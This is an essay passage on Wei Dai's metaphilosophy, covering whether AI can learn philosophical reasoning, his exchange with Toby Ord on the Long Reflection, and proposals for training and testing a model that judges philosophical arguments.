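Dai's move from decision theory to metaphilosophy fits a historical pattern he described in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. Philosophy seems able to make progress on almost any question, but so slowly that it is best used to find faster methods. People used it to work out how science and mathematics proceed, and left individual questions to scientists and mathematicians. They also used it to develop decision theory instead of settling decisions one by one. The natural next step is to use philosophy to work out how philosophy itself proceeds.

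He compared philosophy to a kind of computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that may revise its output at any time. Such a machine can solve a problem by eventually writing the right answer and never changing it, but nobody watching can tell whether that has already happened. Logical induction has the same drawback, since its prices eventually become reliable but nobody can calculate when.

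If this describes human philosophy, training a machine to imitate the results is risky. Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments
- evaluating the ones that exist
- changing, in response to past arguments, how one proposes and evaluates later ones.

In the Sleeping Beauty dispute, for example, Elga had to think of asking what Beauty should believe on learning that it is Monday, and his readers had to judge whether his argument was sound. People who have thought about the puzzle for years approach the next puzzle differently, because they have learned to ask whether a reasoner is counting something twice.

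Dai thought that machine learning might capture evaluation fairly well, and that engineers could then search for the arguments that score best. He thought the other two parts would be very hard to learn, because there are few examples of people proposing important new ideas and nobody can observe the changes inside a thinker's mind. He did not see how anyone could be confident that leaving them out would be safe in the long run.

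LMCA measures the evaluating part. Cooper and colleagues can also measure proposing to some extent, by having one model write a new objection and another rate it after seeing expert ratings of similar objections, and they hope to add this to the index. They have no comparable test of the third part. In the post on the seven models, Claude sometimes gave up the 1/3 answer after reading a series of posts and going through the reasoning step by step, and had 55% confidence in its new answer. It is unclear whether this change of mind was learning or suggestibility.

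One commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, checking them against human reasoning and against each other, and acting only on conclusions that are acceptable under most of the models. Dai replied that this could easily miss an error that all the models shared, because there may be whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody knows to test. He wanted an understanding of philosophy at least as good as our understanding of what mathematicians and scientists do.

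### Can people be trusted to do it?

Dai's more recent writing is about human reasoners as much as artificial ones. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), he argued that people are too flawed to build very powerful technologies safely. Among other flaws, he says, people lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising it, and are easily manipulated with plausible arguments. They also don't understand the nature of philosophy, which leaves them unsure how to fix the other flaws. His examples of overconfidence include the early years of MIRI. If he is right about MIRI, working on these problems did not stop some of the people closest to them from overestimating their own competence.

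Dai meant the name as an alternative to the Long Reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord described in his book *The Precipice*. Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then think for a long time before doing anything irreversible. Dai thought "reflection" suggests that people mainly need more time, when they also need to become better at thinking.

Ord replied that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing, and that most of Dai's list concerned abilities people would need to gain knowledge. He was optimistic because moral and philosophical thought had improved greatly over three thousand years, often when only a few scattered people were free to pursue it. If humanity avoided the traps and kept going, ideally for thousands of years, he expected it to succeed.

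Dai was less confident in the order of events. He thought humanity could not be secure until the correction had largely finished, since flawed people might settle on a wrong answer early or stop, wrongly believing they were done. Ord still preferred to deal with the immediate dangers first, and expected the traps along the way to develop slowly enough for people to notice them.

Ord also raised a problem for direct study. He was sympathetic to Dai's view but unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. A calculator can correct someone who is bad at arithmetic, but philosophy has no such check. It does make sense to claim, more modestly, that people's first judgements are worse than the ones they reach after long discussion. Cooper and colleagues used something like this standard for about 50 of their arguments. Between four and six people rated each argument independently,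 then discussed the set for seven to eight hours. This standard cannot show that humanity as a whole is bad at philosophy, because there is nobody better to compare humanity with.

Dai's hope rests on people having made philosophical progress over a very long time, in ways he calls mysterious, and on protecting the conditions in which they do so. It does not depend on understanding the ability. Someone could accept all of this and conclude that the urgent task is to keep the process going, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

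### Working through particular problems

Critics of direct study doubt that anyone can make progress on such a general subject. A commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking in isolation, and compared this to physicists building particle accelerators to test their theories. Dai asked which philosophical questions such work would clarify, and who had succeeded this way before. The commenter replied that such work had improved their practical judgement and their understanding of their own values, but these gains do not help much with the Sleeping Beauty problem.

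A better reply is that particular problems give us some ways to test our ideas. Dai made a similar point in 2019, when he remarked that the many constraints on decision theory make progress there easier to detect. In Conitzer's coloured rooms example, anyone who thought that EDT was safe for halfers could check the table of bets and see that it was not. General claims about how to do philosophy can seldom be tested so clearly.

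DiGiovanni combines the two approaches. He thinks people should work out standards for philosophical correctness before handing important decisions to AI, but that work on particular questions helps them discover what their standards are. For example, anyone who rejects SIA because its verdict in the presumptuous philosopher case seems absurd is letting an intuition about a case override a principle. They can test whether they really accept that standard by applying it to SSA and the doomsday argument.

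The history of philosophy also gives some support to this approach. Commenters under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* noted that a question tends to stop counting as philosophy once people find a way to answer it. Physics, psychology and much of logic left philosophy this way, as did the mathematics of subjective probability and utility. In each case people found methods for a particular subject without a general theory of philosophical reasoning to guide them. But someone could also study these successes directly. Comparing how probability and logic left philosophy might show what their founders did that people working on anthropic reasoning have not.

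The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If so, it may need no special theory of its own. Dai disagrees, because mathematics has axiomatic set theory and natural science has formal models of induction, while philosophy has nothing comparable. However, the formal model of science he had in mind is the universal prior, which he considers flawed, and scientists had made progress for centuries before anyone proposed it.

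Dai's experience offers little encouragement to people who want to study metaphilosophy directly. In 2023 he wrote that he was not making much progress alone and that virtually nobody else was interested. His slow progress may show only that few people have tried. He also gave a reason to continue even without quick results. Of all the AI-related topics he could work on, metaphilosophy seemed the least likely to do harm.

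### Training a judge of arguments

If machines could learn good philosophical judgement from examples, people might not need a theory of it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog considers it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy. The main difficulty is that people generally cannot verify philosophical answers. Cooper and colleagues point to the same difficulty, since current training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback.

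Rating arguments gets around this, because people who disagree about the answer to Newcomb's problem can still agree that a particular argument about it is confused. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines whether the expert ratings in LMCA, originally a test, can also be used for training. If they can, a model could judge the work of other models that are learning to write arguments.

A simple experiment could test whether such training produces a general ability. Researchers could train a judge only on arguments about decision theory, then test it on arguments about ethics. If it agreed with experts in ethics much more often than an untrained judge did, that would be evidence that the skill carries over. If it improved only on decision theory, that would support Dai's suggestion that competence is a vector, meaning that a good judge in one area might be a poor one in another.

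Either result would leave open whether the experts' judgement is worth copying. Schwarz and Heighn, for example, would probably give very different ratings to the objection that an agent should refuse to pay Omega because the coin has already landed, and each would have reasons. A model trained on one side's ratings would learn to find that side's arguments strong, and its agreement with those experts would look like good judgement.
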